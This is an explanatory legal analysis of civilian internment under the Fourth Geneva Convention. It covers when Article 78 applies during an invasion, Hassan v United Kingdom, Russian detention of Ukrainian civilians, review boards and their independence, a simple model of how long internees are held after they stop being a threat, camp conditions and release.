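Sassòli's rule-by-rule approach avoids this. He also points out that Article 78 both limits an occupier's power to intern and is the source of that power. If the law of occupation does not apply during an invasion, as the strict reading holds, the invading army arguably has no legal basis for detaining dangerous civilians. A government that favours this reading can hardly claim the power to intern under Article 78 while rejecting the right of appeal that comes with it.

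The International Court of Justice came close to Sassòli's approach in its 2024 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territories. It found that Israel still had obligations in Gaza after withdrawing its troops in 2005, "commensurate with the degree of its effective control". The court was considering how an occupation ends. The EJIL: Talk! post finds no good practical reason to treat its beginning differently, but the court has not said that the same approach applies there.

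The ICRC's own position is that protections for individuals can apply before an invader has to govern. It sets this out in the 2025 Commentary on Article 6, which covers when the Convention starts and stops applying. A footnote lists Article 78 among these protections. On this view, from the first day of the invasion, the army needs imperative reasons of security to intern the electrician, and he has a right to appeal.

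Article 78 only partly fits that category. An advancing army needs no resources to obey its ban on needless internment, but the article also requires the army to set up a procedure and a body to hear appeals. Critics could fairly call this a positive duty that needs time and stable control. The best reply is that by the time an appeal is due, the army will normally have moved the electrician to a camp behind the lines, where it controls him completely, whoever governs his village.

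### Hassan v United Kingdom

*Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, records in detail how British forces screened a captive during the invasion of Iraq. The invasion began on 20 March 2003. By 5 April British forces had captured Basra, and they then began to arrest senior members of the Ba'ath Party. Khadim Hassan, a party official and a general in its Al-Quds Army, went into hiding and left his 22-year-old brother Tarek and a cousin to protect the family home.

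Early on 23 April British soldiers came to the house to arrest Khadim. According to their unit's log, they found Tarek on the roof with an AK-47, and found other firearms and documents of intelligence value inside. They took him to Camp Bucca, a detention camp in southern Iraq that Britain had set up and the United States by then ran. The British registered captives of uncertain status as prisoners of war, so Tarek was given a wristband with a code that marked him as a soldier.

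British and American interrogators at the camp twice interviewed people captured in planned raids. They wanted to identify fighters with useful information and to establish whether there were reasonable grounds to suspect any captured civilian of being a security risk or a criminal. If there were none, the rules required his immediate release. On the evening of 23 April, Tarek told American interrogators that football was his life and that he knew the soldiers had come because of his brother. They thought him innocent, but noted that he might be able to provide information about others. For the reasons Teferra gives, having such information would not alone have been a ground for internment.

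Interrogators interviewed Tarek a second time on the morning of 25 April. They concluded that he was telling the truth, that his arrest was a case of mistaken identity and that he had no intelligence value. They recommended moving him to the civilian pen, and he was there by that evening. The court calculated that they had cleared him less than 38 hours after he entered the camp.

Tarek nevertheless stayed at Camp Bucca for another week. The British database recorded that he left by coach for nearby Umm Qasr just after midnight on 2 May, and gave the reason as "End of Hostilities". On 27 April the British command had ordered its forces to free as many detainees as possible before the fighting officially ended, so he seems to have left in a general release and not because of his own clearance. Another detainee said that the British had decided to free everyone aged 55 or over, and that he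 had left in a batch of 200. By 22 May Britain had captured and processed 3,738 people in Iraq and released all but 361.

Tarek's family did not hear from him again. On 1 September a stranger phoned a cousin to say that someone had found a body near Samara, about 700 kilometres from the camp, in an area British forces had never occupied. Khadim said that his brother had eight bullet wounds in the chest and that his hands were tied. The British did not send Tarek's details to the ICRC until 25 July, almost three months after his release, because they were updating a computer system. The family had learned where he was only from a fellow detainee.

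#### What the court required

Khadim complained that the British had held Tarek to make Khadim surrender, which would have amounted to hostage-taking. The judges found the evidence for this imprecise and second-hand, and thought Tarek's quick clearance for release counted against it. They found no evidence that British forces were responsible for Tarek's death.

The harder question concerned Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which is unrelated to the Article 5 on spies. It lists the grounds on which a state may detain people, and internment is not among them. A state can suspend the right to liberty in wartime by lodging a formal notice called a derogation, but Britain had not done so. Instead, it became the first government to ask the court to interpret that right in light of the Geneva Conventions.

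The judges agreed and found no violation, by 13 votes to four. They noted that no state had ever derogated to detain people under the Geneva Conventions in a war between states. They held that in such a war a state may intern prisoners of war and dangerous civilians without a derogation, provided that it expressly relies on the law of war and follows its rules. The detention must not be arbitrary. The review body need not be a court, but it must be impartial and its procedure fair enough to protect against arbitrary detention. The first review should take place "shortly after" the arrest, with further reviews at frequent intervals, so that anyone the state may not hold is freed without undue delay.

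Robert Spano and three other judges dissented. They argued that the European Convention already provides for war through derogation, which a state must declare openly and which courts can examine. Spano thought that states had not derogated for wars abroad because they believed the European Convention did not apply there, so the lack of derogations proved little. He also warned that a civilian could now be interned indefinitely, as long as the security reasons lasted. His reading follows the text more closely, but the majority's has the practical advantage that a government can use the exception only if it accepts the limits and reviews of the Geneva Conventions.

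The judgment does little to settle the start date. The judges did not say how many days "shortly after" meant, and they declined to decide whether two interviews were an adequate safeguard, since Tarek had left the camp within days. Under Pejic's proposal he would never have become an internee, because the British held him for only nine days. The judges also did not resolve the dispute about invasion and occupation, saying that the Geneva Conventions applied in either case. But interrogators examined Tarek twice within two days, while major combat operations were still officially under way, which weakens the claim that individual assessment is impossible during an invasion. It is less certain how carefully they screened the other captives, and most of the evidence came from the British government.

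### Ukrainian civilians in Russian custody

Russia's detention of Ukrainian civilians since February 2022 shows the harm that can follow when a state issues no internment orders. The EJIL: Talk! post refers to reports of arbitrary and abusive detention from the beginning of the invasion, and says Russia is not known to have applied any of the Convention's safeguards for civilian internees.

In June 2023 the UN human rights office reported 864 cases of arbitrary detention by Russia in the first 15 months of the war in Ukraine, and said Russian forces had summarily executed 77 of these detainees. It also recorded 75 cases of arbitrary detention by Ukraine. In April 2024 experts appointed under the Moscow Mechanism, an investigation procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), concluded that Russia had arbitrarily detained large numbers of Ukrainian civilians.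 In March 2025 the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine classified Russia's enforced disappearances as crimes against humanity. An enforced disappearance is a detention that the state refuses to acknowledge, or in which it conceals what has happened to the person.

Detentions have continued since then. *Zatýkání, mučení a deportace*, in the Czech daily Hospodářské noviny, says UN human rights experts told Moscow in December 2025 that its forces were reportedly detaining civilians in occupied areas systematically and without justification. The newspaper describes thousands of people held in places ranging from cellars and garages to ordinary prisons, some of them inside Russia. Moving detainees to Russia also conflicts with the ban on deporting protected persons from occupied territory.

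The newest figure, from August 2026, is a UN estimate that Russia still holds more than 16,000 civilians, many of them without contact with the outside world (Associated Press, *Over 16,000 civilians detained by Russia during the war in Ukraine*, 2026). UN staff have interviewed 403 civilians after their release, and about 85% reported torture or other ill-treatment. Russia has not let the UN visit its detention sites, so nobody can check the estimate by counting detainees. The 403 are people whom Russia chose to free and the UN was able to reach, and those still in custody may have fared better or worse. Even so, a rate this high among several hundred people is hard to attribute to a few guards.

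Russia rejects the accusations and maintains that its army respects humanitarian law, the Moldovan broadcaster Pro TV reports in *Peste 16.000 de civili ucraineni sunt încă privați de libertate în Rusia*. The UN presented the figures at a Security Council meeting, which Maria Zabolotskaya, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, accused NATO states of using as part of a disinformation campaign. This general denial does not give the legal ground for holding each person or identify the body that reviews the detention. If Russia said it was interning these civilians under the Convention, it would have to provide both.

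The uncertainty about invasion matters for some of these detainees. Russian troops held parts of the Kyiv region for about five weeks in early 2022 and took some local civilians to Russia when they withdrew. Under the strictest reading of the Convention, a government could argue that parts of this area were never occupied and that Article 78 never protected the people seized there. The 2025 Commentary's reading rules out that argument.

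The two-week proposal would make less difference. Under the Čelebići test, confinement is already unlawful if the captor denies a civilian the required review, and after four years it hardly matters whether internment began on the first day or the fifteenth. A fixed start date would help most in the first few weeks of detention, and with governments that want to follow the rules but have not decided when the rules start to apply.

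## How the review of internment works

Review is meant to catch two kinds of error. A screening officer may intern the electrician on a false accusation, or the decision may be right in March but out of date by September because the sabotage cell has broken up. Article 43 sets out the procedure for a state's own territory, and Article 78 for occupied territory. Both cover assigned residence as well as internment.

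### Articles 43 and 78 side by side

The two articles follow the same broad pattern but differ in many details. The table below compares them using the text in the *Geneva Conventions Act 1957*.

| | Article 43 (own territory) | Article 78 (occupied territory) |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | No procedure | A "regular procedure" that the occupier prescribes |
| First review | Reconsideration "as soon as possible" | An appeal, with a decision "with the least possible delay" |
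| Who reviews | An "appropriate court or administrative board" | A "competent body" for periodic review; none specified for appeals |
| Later reviews | "At least twice yearly" | "If possible every six months" |
| Who is told | The Protecting Power receives names and review decisions, unless the internee objects | No rule in the article itself |

Article 78 does not specify who hears the appeal, but Pictet wrote in 1958 that the occupier had to follow Article 43 in designing its procedure, and that the decision would never rest with one individual. He explained the reason in his comments on Article 35, which gives civilians a similar review if a state refuses to let them leave. Delegates in 1949 insisted on a board because they did not want a person's fate to depend on a single official, and they thought a majority vote more likely to be impartial. During the Second World War some states had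 gone further and set up advisory panels of independent people of standing.

Article 78 is stricter than Article 43 in that it requires an occupier to follow a set procedure even for its first decision to intern someone, whereas Article 43 applies only once a person has been interned. A commander in occupied territory who interns a villager on his own authority therefore breaches Article 78 before any appeal is due.

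The first review seems to depend on the internee asking for it, since Article 43 "entitles" him to it and Article 78 gives him a right of appeal. Later reviews are automatic, but under both articles they follow a first review that has upheld the order. Read literally, the articles might leave an internee who never learned of his right to appeal with no review at all. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and a state can avoid the problem by starting the first review itself.

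#### "At least twice yearly" and "if possible every six months"

The obligation to review internment is firmer in a state's own territory, though lawyers often describe both articles as requiring review every six months. There, "at least twice yearly" is a minimum with no exceptions. A government that has interned 20,000 people and has only three boards to hear their cases must appoint more.

In occupied territory, the words "if possible" qualify only the six-month interval, not the duty to review, so an occupier that stops reviewing cases altogether breaches the Convention. But if it reviews the electrician's case after nine months, it can argue that fighting near the camp or a shortage of interpreters made an earlier review impossible. He would have spent three more months in the camp, perhaps for no reason, and would find it hard to prove that the occupier could have acted sooner.

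If Pictet's remark that the occupier must follow Article 43 applied to the timetable, it would remove this difference. It would also leave the words "if possible" without effect, which is a strong reason not to read it that way. A more reasonable reading is that six months is the normal limit in occupied territory, and that the occupier must give a better reason than inconvenience for each longer gap.

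Six months is not a recommended interval in either setting. The words "at least" in Article 43 leave room for more frequent reviews, and nothing in Article 78 prevents them.

#### Who learns of the decision

The Protecting Power is the neutral state that looks after the interests of the internee's country. Article 43 requires the detaining government to send it the names of internees and the decisions of the review body. An internee can object, as a refugee might to keep his own government from learning where he is. Commenting on a similar duty in Article 35, Pictet explained that the Protecting Power would have cause to intervene if the reasons given seemed inadequate or the procedure irregular.

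Protecting Powers have rarely overseen internment as the drafters planned, because states have appointed them in only a handful of wars since 1949. The ICRC partly makes up for this by visiting internees, but it normally keeps its findings confidential. In occupied territory, the army must still report an internment or a release to its information bureau, but it has no express duty to report what the review body decided.

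### One review, step by step

If the electrician appeals under Article 78, the Convention gives only an outline of the procedure. EJIL: Talk! concludes that states need to work out the rest themselves, and finds that their rules tend to be missing or inadequate, even in some of the military manuals that cover the subject.

Other rules add some detail to the Convention's. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, sets out basic guarantees for detainees. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. The US government announced in 2011 that it would apply the principles of Article 75 in wars between states out of a sense of legal obligation. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main human rights treaty on detention, provides for access to a court.

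The ICRC's guidelines on internment come from Pejic's 2005 article, *Procedural principles and safeguards for internment/administrative detention in armed conflict*. She drew on humanitarian law, human rights law and non-binding UN standards, and proposed the resulting principles as a minimum for all security detention, in war or outside it. She argued that states not party to the human rights treaties should follow the principles as a matter of policy.

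#### Notice of reasons

The electrician first needs to know why the army is holding him. Neither Article 43 nor Article 78 expressly requires the army to tell him. Article 75 of the Protocol requires a state to promptly tell people it arrests, detains or interns for actions related to the conflict why it has done so, in a language they understand. Article 9 of the Covenant requires the state to give reasons at the time of arrest.

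The ICRC principles include the same right, and call for enough detail to let the internee challenge the decision. The electrician cannot answer a claim that he is "a threat to security", but if the army tells him that he helped to destroy the railway transformer on the night of 3 March, he can name the people he was with that night. The Convention's right of appeal would be of little use without such information, so an occupier that is not a party to the Protocol has a weak case for withholding it.

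#### The chance to answer

The Convention does not require a hearing. In his comments on Article 35, Pictet accepted that governments could choose an oral or a written procedure, but he thought civilians should have the widest possible opportunity to plead their cause. The ICRC principles would let an internee and his lawyer attend the review in person.

*Administrative Detention in Armed Conflict* calls these principles "relatively ambitious", especially for wartime, and gives attendance and legal representation as examples. The objection has some force, because an army with thousands of internees in several camps would need escorts, interpreters and secure rooms for every hearing. In 2012 the ICRC consulted government experts in Pretoria about detention in non-international conflicts. They generally considered the ICRC's full range of safeguards relevant to preventing arbitrary detention.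 That shows some support for the safeguards, but it doesn't mean the experts accepted a duty to provide them.

Tarek Hassan's case suggests why having internees attend their reviews is worth the effort. Interrogators cleared him after questioning him in person, but a board that read only the arrest log, which mentioned a rifle, might well have kept him interned.

#### Legal help

Article 72 of the Convention gives people on trial in occupied territory a right to a lawyer of their choice, but this right does not extend to reviews of internment. Internees have no express right to a lawyer when they ask to be released, although Article 113 requires the detaining power to let them consult one about documents such as wills and powers of attorney.

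Pejic (2019) states in *Procedural Safeguards for Internment/Administrative Detention* that an independent body "must" carry out the review, but that an internee "should" be allowed legal assistance. The weaker "should" fits the law, because the main support for legal assistance in 2005 came from non-binding principles on detention that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1988.

Group Captain Tim Wood, the head of New Zealand's military police, describes British military doctrine on reviews in a question-and-answer post on the ICRC's law and policy blog (ICRC, 2024). Internees have the right to attend and take part in the review, but they are assisted by a representative instead of having full legal representation. The reviewers have their own legal adviser. Wood, a military lawyer who worked on reviews in Iraq while serving with British forces, considers the reviewers' access to legal advice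 progress, but he doubts that they can make the best-informed decisions if the internee is restricted in how he presents his case.

A representative without legal training could still help the electrician, because his case depends mostly on facts. Someone who can leave the camp, check the depot's records and talk to his neighbours may help him more than a lawyer who cannot. A lawyer matters more when the dispute is about whether the established facts amount to imperative reasons of security.

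#### Secret evidence

The army's case may depend on the informer, whose life could be in danger if the electrician learned his name. Neither the Convention nor Article 75 contains a rule on secret evidence. Human rights bodies have tried to set a minimum, and in 2014 the UN Human Rights Committee stated that a security detainee must be told at least the essence of the evidence behind the decision.

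The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in 2009, in a case about foreign terrorism suspects Britain had held without charge. Security-cleared lawyers, known as special advocates, had seen the secret material and argued for the detainees, but could not discuss it with them afterwards. The judges accepted this as long as each detainee knew enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. They found a violation where the material disclosed to the detainee consisted of general assertions and the decision rested mainly on secret material. The case did not involve a war between states, and since Hassan, a state relying on the Geneva Conventions may not have to fully meet the same standard.

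A summary of the evidence is sometimes enough. If the army tells the electrician that a witness placed him at the depot on a certain night, he can offer an alibi without learning who the witness was. But if only one person could have seen him there, even a summary would expose the informer, and the board has to ask the questions the electrician cannot, such as whether the informer owes him money or wants his job.

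#### The standard of proof

Articles 42 and 78 define the kind of danger that justifies internment, but do not specify how certain the state must be or who has to prove the danger. Courts have supplied tests for the initial decision to intern, such as the "reasonable grounds" test in the Čelebići appeal. For continuing detention, the Human Rights Committee considers that the state must show that the person poses a threat that alternative measures cannot address, and that this burden grows heavier as the detention gets longer.

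This approach suits wartime internment too, because evidence about a threat gets weaker with age. After two years, the informer's statement is old and the railway may no longer carry troops. The electrician can do little to produce new evidence in his favour, because good conduct in a camp where he cannot sabotage anything doesn't show that he would live peacefully if he were free.

The outcome of a review therefore depends largely on what the reviewers ask. If they ask whether anything has changed since the last review, they will usually find that nothing has, and the internment will continue. If they ask whether the army would be justified in interning the person today, the army has to make its case again. The second question is closer to the purpose of review, which EJIL: Talk! describes as establishing whether the reasons that made internment necessary still exist.

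#### The decision and the power to release

Article 43 requires the court or board to reconsider each case "with a view to the favourable amendment of the initial decision, if circumstances permit". A favourable amendment could mean release or a move from the camp to assigned residence. The phrase suggests that a periodic review should not make the internee's position worse.

Neither article explicitly says that the review body can order a release. In the Čelebići case, the judges found the camp's military commission inadequate partly because it could not do so. Wood also thinks that reviewers must be able to make binding decisions on whether the internment is valid, whether it should continue and for how long. A review by an officer who can only recommend release falls short of the "appeal" that Article 78 requires. Internees must be released once the reasons for their internment no longer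 exist, whether or not a review is due.

The Convention does not require reviewers to give the internee written reasons, but New Zealand's military manual does. Under the manual, reviewers must record their decision and reasons in writing and give them to the internee, and to the Protecting Power, the ICRC or both. Written reasons also let the next reviewers see what information the earlier decision relied on and check whether that information is still true.

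#### Access to a court

Under the Covenant, anyone a state detains may ask a court to rule without delay on whether the detention is lawful, and to order release if it is not. The Human Rights Committee decided in 2001 that states may not weaken this right even in an emergency. It has since accepted that a specialised tribunal may sometimes replace an ordinary court, if the tribunal is independent of the government or judicially independent in deciding the case.

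The Geneva Convention requires only an administrative board or "competent body", and in Hassan the European Court accepted this under the European Convention on Human Rights. Lawyers dispute whether such a body is also enough under the Covenant, because they disagree about how far the law of war displaces human rights law where the two differ. Pejic's principles avoid this dispute by requiring an "independent and impartial body", though they assume that the state has formally suspended the right to liberty, as the Covenant allows. Whether the body's members can overrule the army probably matters more to the electrician than what the body is called.

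### Whether a military board can be independent

The state that holds the internee normally sets up the review body, and in a war zone its members are often soldiers. Vité and Gallino repeat Pictet's requirement that these bodies offer "the necessary guarantees of independence and impartiality". Sceptics doubt that an officer in the forces that captured the internee can be independent or impartial.

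Wood rejects the claim that a military lawyer cannot judge objectively, arguing that the armed forces train legal advisers and select them for operations to apply the law "without fear or favour". Rules can also strengthen their independence. Under New Zealand's manual, the Detention Authority, the official who decides on detention, must not be subject to the command or influence of the commander whose force captured or is holding the person. Wood would apply the same rule to the legal adviser.

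British doctrine divides detention decisions and their review between two authorities. The Detention Authority makes the first decision and supervises detention. It may belong to the chain of command, but must be satisfied that there is a legal basis and proper grounds for holding each person. A separate Detention Review Authority reviews the decision early on and at frequent intervals. Its members must come from outside the operational chain of command, and its legal adviser should not be the one who advised on the first decision. New Zealand uses the name "Detention Authority" for the body that corresponds to Britain's Detention Review Authority.

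New Zealand's manual also requires a review every 28 days, whether or not the internee asks for one. That is 13 reviews a year, while Article 43 requires two. But the commander of the place of detention carries out these reviews, which weakens them. He may be independent of the unit that made the arrest, but he is a single officer, and Pictet thought that one person should never decide. He will know how the electrician behaves in the camp, but probably much less about whether the sabotage cell still exists. The 28-day check usefully supplements review by an independent body but does not replace it.

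#### Wood's experience in Iraq

Wood joined the reviews at a camp early in the Iraq war. British forces had detained large numbers of people, mostly Iraqis but some foreigners, in the southern provinces to "clear the battlespace". The British convened tribunals to decide whom to release and on what basis to hold the rest. Wood was confident that his team's conclusions were independent because he had taken no part in the original decisions. The legal teams sometimes reminded commanders of their duties under the Geneva Conventions because they were worried about how the camp treated certain detainees.

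He also recalls that, with so many detainees, the reviewers had little time to find out why each had been detained, beyond where he had been at the time. They had no earlier judgement to defer to, but they also had little evidence to examine. This independence helps a detainee whom soldiers picked up for being in the wrong street more than it helps the electrician, who faces a specific accusation that someone needs to investigate.

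Later in the war, when Britain was fighting insurgents rather than the Iraqi state, official inquiries raised concerns about the independence of reviews. Reviews took place regularly, but some decision-makers and advisers appeared to come from among those responsible for the capture. The inquiries suggested that a judicial officer, such as a civilian judge, should lead reviews once conditions were more settled. Wood accepts that civilians are more separate from the chain of command, but he warns that sending untrained people of any profession into a conflict zone is risky. If the risk is too great, he would settle for a military panel that always includes a legal adviser.

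The two sides partly mean different things by independence. Wood mainly wants reviewers to be independent of the commander who made the arrest, and an army can arrange this by choosing officers from elsewhere. A sceptic may want reviewers to be independent of the state's interest in winning the war. No officer of that state can fully offer this, and a civilian judge it appoints may not either, although secure tenure would make it easier for the judge to rule against the government. The Convention does not require this second kind of independence, since it lets the detaining state set up its own administrative board. A military board can therefore meet the treaty's standard if its members are outside the chain of command and can order release. The argument for relying on officers alone is much weaker in a long occupation, where courts can sit safely.

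Even an independent board can do poor work. Wood doubts that bringing in outsiders guarantees a reasoned decision. Under New Zealand's manual, board members should have experience of fact-finding and some knowledge of military matters. Reviewers also need the confidence to disagree with commanders, who Wood says from experience can give them a "distinctly frosty" reception. He thinks the simplest remedy for a shortage of independent advisers is for states to deploy more of them.

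### When a review only repeats the last one

Wood's most serious criticism is of reviews that took place on time but changed nothing. Citing the later inquiries, he told the ICRC that reviewers in Iraq too often restated earlier facts and opinions without any real investigation, making the review little more than a "rubber-stamp" of the previous decision. He allows that the large numbers involved may have been partly to blame. As a military insider, Wood has little reason to exaggerate such a failing, but he gives no figures for how often it happened.

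He proposes that every review test the reasons for internment, as well as whether officers followed the procedure, and end in release if those reasons no longer justify it. In the electrician's case, a reviewer who reads that he "remains a threat due to involvement in sabotage" could copy the sentence and sign. A thorough reviewer would find out whether anyone had spoken to the informer since the arrest, whether the railway had been attacked again, and whether the army could now protect the transformers with a guard or a fence. This takes perhaps a day instead of ten minutes, a serious burden for an army with thousands of internees.

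#### An illustration: how long a missed release lasts

A simple model illustrates how the quality of reviews and the time between them affect how long people stay interned after they stop being a threat. Its numbers do not come from any real camp. Suppose an internee stops being a threat at a random moment between two reviews. Reviews take place every T months, and at each one the reviewers have a probability d of noticing that the threat has gone. The internee leaves as soon as they notice.

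Once the reasons for internment end, an internee waits on average half a review interval, or T/2, for the next review. If each review has probability d of detecting that the reasons have ended, it takes 1/d reviews on average to detect this. The first comes after T/2 and each further one adds T, so the average overstay is T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2). The table gives the results for the Convention's six-month interval and New Zealand's 28-day interval.

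| Chance that a review notices | Average overstay, reviews every six months | Average overstay, reviews every 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| d = 0.5 | 9 months | 6 weeks |
| d = 0.1 | 57 months | About 9 months |

If reviews take place every six months and always detect that the reason for internment has ended, an internee is held three months too long on average. If each review has a 50% chance of detecting it, the average is nine months, and with a 10% chance it is almost five years. Reviews every 28 days with a 10% chance of detecting it produce about the same delay as six-monthly reviews with a 50% chance.

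Doubling the chance of noticing that internment is no longer justified (d) always shortens the average overstay somewhat more than doubling the frequency of reviews does. With reviews every six months and d = 0.5, the average overstay is nine months. Raising d to 1 would cut it to three months, while holding reviews every three months would cut it to four and a half. Article 78 requires six-monthly reviews only "if possible". If an occupier reviews every nine months instead, the average overstay at d = 0.5 rises to thirteen and a half months.

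The formula changes for someone who was never a threat, such as a victim of a malicious informer. His overstay starts on the day of his arrest, so its average length is the wait for his first review plus T(1/d − 1). With six-monthly reviews and d = 0.5, he is held for an average of six months after that first review. A prompt first hearing helps him little if the reviewers accept whatever is in the file.

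These results depend on several assumptions:

- The threat ends once and does not return, at a moment unrelated to the review timetable.
- Reviews come at exact intervals, and release follows at once.
- Nothing else frees the internee, such as a general release or the end of the war.
- Every review has the same chance of noticing, whatever happened at earlier ones.

The last assumption is the least realistic. An officer who reads the same file 13 times a year is likely to make the same mistake each time, so frequent reviews may help much less than the model predicts. The chance of noticing that a threat has ended also differs between internees. Suppose reviewers always notice for half of them, but have only a one-in-ten chance at each review for the other half, perhaps because the evidence against them is secret. With six-monthly reviews, the average overstay is 30 months, but putting the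 average chance of noticing, 0.55, into the formula would give about eight.

The model also leaves out mistaken releases. Reviewers who are quicker to conclude that a threat has passed will release some people who are still dangerous, and a government will care about those releases at least as much as about overstays.

Release rates alone do not show how good reviews are. A court that rarely frees anyone, as with Israeli military courts in administrative detention cases, may be failing to release people who pose no threat, or the army may have interned few such people. A state could get a better estimate by having a second panel review a sample of files without knowing the first panel's decisions. If the second panel often recommended release where the first had not, at least one of them would be getting many cases wrong.

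## How internees must be treated and when they must be released

While the electrician waits for a review to clear him, he lives under the camp rules in Articles 79 to 135 of the Fourth Convention, which make up more than a third of the treaty. The text published by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) even limits the price of soap in the camp canteen. Most of the rules follow from the idea that the army may take away his freedom of movement to keep him away from the railway, but may otherwise restrict him only as much as a secure camp requires.

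### What an internee keeps

Under Article 80, internees keep their "full civil capacity", meaning the legal power to own property, make contracts, marry and go to court, and they may use it as far as internment allows. The electrician still owns his workshop, and he can sign a power of attorney so that his brother can sell the van. If a customer sues him, the army must tell the court that it is holding him if he asks, and must try to prevent his detention from harming his case.

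Under Article 81, the army must feed and house an internee and give him medical care for free, and may not deduct the cost from his wages or allowances. It must also support his wife and children if they cannot support themselves. The Guide to Humanitarian Law notes a similar duty towards civilians who cannot earn a living because of assigned residence. Article 98 also entitles internees to a regular allowance, enough to buy things like tobacco and toiletries.

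Article 82 requires the army to keep interned members of a family in the same camp, if possible in their own quarters. Internees may also ask for children left at home without parental care to join them. A child who threatens nobody may then be interned, which is in tension with the rule that only security can justify internment. The best defence is that the parent makes the request for the child's sake. A government that interned the children without such a request could not rely on this defence.

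The army must also house and administer internees separately from prisoners of war and from anyone it holds for another reason, such as convicts. Camp Bucca, for instance, had a separate pen for civilians.

Work is voluntary for internees under Article 95, and those who take a job may give it up after six weeks, on eight days' notice. By contrast, a captor may compel captured soldiers of ordinary rank to work for as little as a quarter of a Swiss franc a day, the minimum under Article 62 of the Third Convention. The exceptions for civilians are narrow, allowing the army to require interned doctors to treat fellow internees and to assign people to kitchen duty, camp maintenance or air-raid protection.

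Every six months the internees elect a committee by secret ballot. The authorities can reject a member, but must give their reasons to the Protecting Power. The committee may check the canteen's accounts, take charge of relief parcels and pass on complaints. The camp may not punish anyone for complaining, even if the complaint is unfounded.

#### Letters and visits

Within a week of reaching the camp, the electrician must be able to send his family a card with his address and state of health. After that, the army may limit his outgoing mail, but must allow at least two letters and four cards a month. Article 116 entitles him to regular visits, especially from close relatives, while the Third Convention gives prisoners of war no right to family visits. The Guide to Humanitarian Law adds that the main rules on internment have become customary law, which binds states through their general practice.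 One of these rules, listed in a 2005 ICRC study, extends visits to people detained in non-international conflicts.

A camp may have to stop visits for a time, for instance because of shelling nearby, but such a measure can be hard to tell from a punishment. According to Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026), the ICRC's 2025 Commentary lists the suspension of detainees' family visits as an example of collective punishment and treats the purpose of the measure as decisive. If the army cancels all visits because the enemy has captured one of its officers, it is punishing people who had nothing to do with the capture. Governments rarely admit to that purpose, so the Commentary's test relies on what officials have said and whether the measure outlasted its supposed security reason. The test is much weaker when officials have said nothing.

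#### Discipline and escape

If the electrician climbs the fence and guards catch him, Article 120 allows only disciplinary punishment, even if he has tried to escape before. The commandant may confine him for up to 30 days, but not in a prison, and must first let him explain himself and call witnesses. While confined, he can still send and receive letters and spend two hours a day outdoors. The rule for prisoners of war is slightly more lenient, since one who rejoins his own forces and is later recaptured cannot be punished for the escape.

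The Convention has no rule on whether an escape may count against an internee at the next review. It should count for little, because an innocent internee has at least as much reason to escape as a saboteur.

#### Where the rules bend

Many of these rules are qualified. The army must group internees by nationality, language and customs "as far as possible" and give families separate quarters "wherever possible". Other rules set a fixed minimum, such as the monthly quota of letters or the monthly medical inspection at which staff weigh each internee. Fixed minimums are easier to check, and a commandant short of huts and fuel will find it harder to excuse a failure to meet them.

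Treating all internees the same can also be inadequate. The 2025 Commentary gives the example of a camp that serves everyone the same rations, which harms people who need a special diet or whose religion forbids some of the food. The ICRC also now interprets the ban on exposing protected persons to "public curiosity", written in the age of newspapers and newsreels, as covering social media. A guard who posts a video of the electrician in his cell would breach it.

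Bad treatment does not by itself make an internment unlawful. Pejic explains in the ICRC's *Civilian internment in international armed conflict* (2024) that the crime of unlawful confinement concerns the grounds and process of internment, while the law deals with acts such as murder and torture separately. So cold huts do not entitle the electrician to release, and good conditions do not justify holding him without grounds.

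### Visits by outsiders

The commandant is responsible for applying the Convention in the camp and is also the person internees are most likely to complain about. Article 143 therefore lets delegates of the Protecting Power and the ICRC go wherever protected persons are held, choose which places to see, enter every part of them and interview people without witnesses. The government may not limit the length or frequency of visits. The ICRC's delegates need its approval, but it may refuse visits only for "imperative military necessity", and then only as an exceptional and temporary measure.

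Delegates are free to choose which places they visit, so a government cannot show them only a model camp. Private interviews matter because an internee is unlikely to describe a beating in front of a guard. The Third Convention contains almost the same rule for prisoners of war, and the ICRC's legal casebook calls such practical arrangements key to ensuring treatment meets the required standard.

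Since states seldom appoint Protecting Powers, the ICRC is the only visitor with this right in most wars. If a government turns it away, many of the other safeguards stop working too. The camp must keep a record of punishments for the Protecting Power to inspect, and it must investigate every death that a guard may have caused and send the Protecting Power a report. These documents protect internees very little if nobody outside reads them. Visits also make it harder for a detainee to vanish, because a delegate who has recorded his name can ask about him on the next visit.

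Outsiders must then rely on the accounts of people who have already been freed, as the UN does for Ukrainian civilians in Russian custody. These accounts can establish that abuse took place, but they come too late to protect the people who give them from that abuse.

Even when visits go ahead, delegates cannot order a commandant to do anything, and the public may learn nothing because the ICRC normally keeps its findings confidential. The ICRC accepts confidentiality in exchange for access. Its critics could fairly reply that a government can ignore private criticism without consequence. Still, a commandant who expects a visit has a reason to behave better, and a state that bars visitors for years cannot call the ban temporary.

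### Release during the war

Article 132 requires the detaining power to release each internee "as soon as the reasons which necessitated his internment no longer exist", whether or not a review is due. If the army catches the rest of the sabotage cell in August and concludes that the electrician can do no harm alone, it must free him then, even if his next review is in November.

The 2025 Commentary treats the duty to release internees as unilateral, so a state may not delay an internee's release until the enemy frees someone in return.

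The second paragraph of Article 132 does require warring states to try to negotiate agreements to release certain classes of internee, or to send them home or to a neutral country. These classes include in particular children, pregnant women, mothers of infants and young children, the wounded and sick, and people the state has held for a long time. Since anyone who is no longer a threat must be released anyway, these agreements matter most for people whom the state still considers dangerous.

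The obligation is only to "endeavour", which gives civilians less protection than soldiers, because the Third Convention requires a captor to send home seriously wounded and sick prisoners of war during the fighting. The gap is smaller in practice. For example, a saboteur who has lost the use of his hands is probably no longer a threat, and the first paragraph of Article 132 would then require his release without any agreement.

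### Release after the war

Article 133 requires internment to end "as soon as possible after the close of hostilities". The law of war provides no basis for interning anyone beyond that point, so a government that still fears the electrician must find a ground in other law or release him. Article 133 lets it keep him only if he faces criminal proceedings for something more than a breach of camp discipline, or is serving a sentence. If the army had charged him over the transformer, it could hold him through his trial and any prison term.

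Article 46 sets a parallel but wider rule for a state's own territory. The state must cancel all remaining restrictive measures against protected persons as soon as possible after hostilities close. These include assigned residence, milder controls such as a duty to report to the police, and restrictions on their property, which the state lifts in accordance with its own law.

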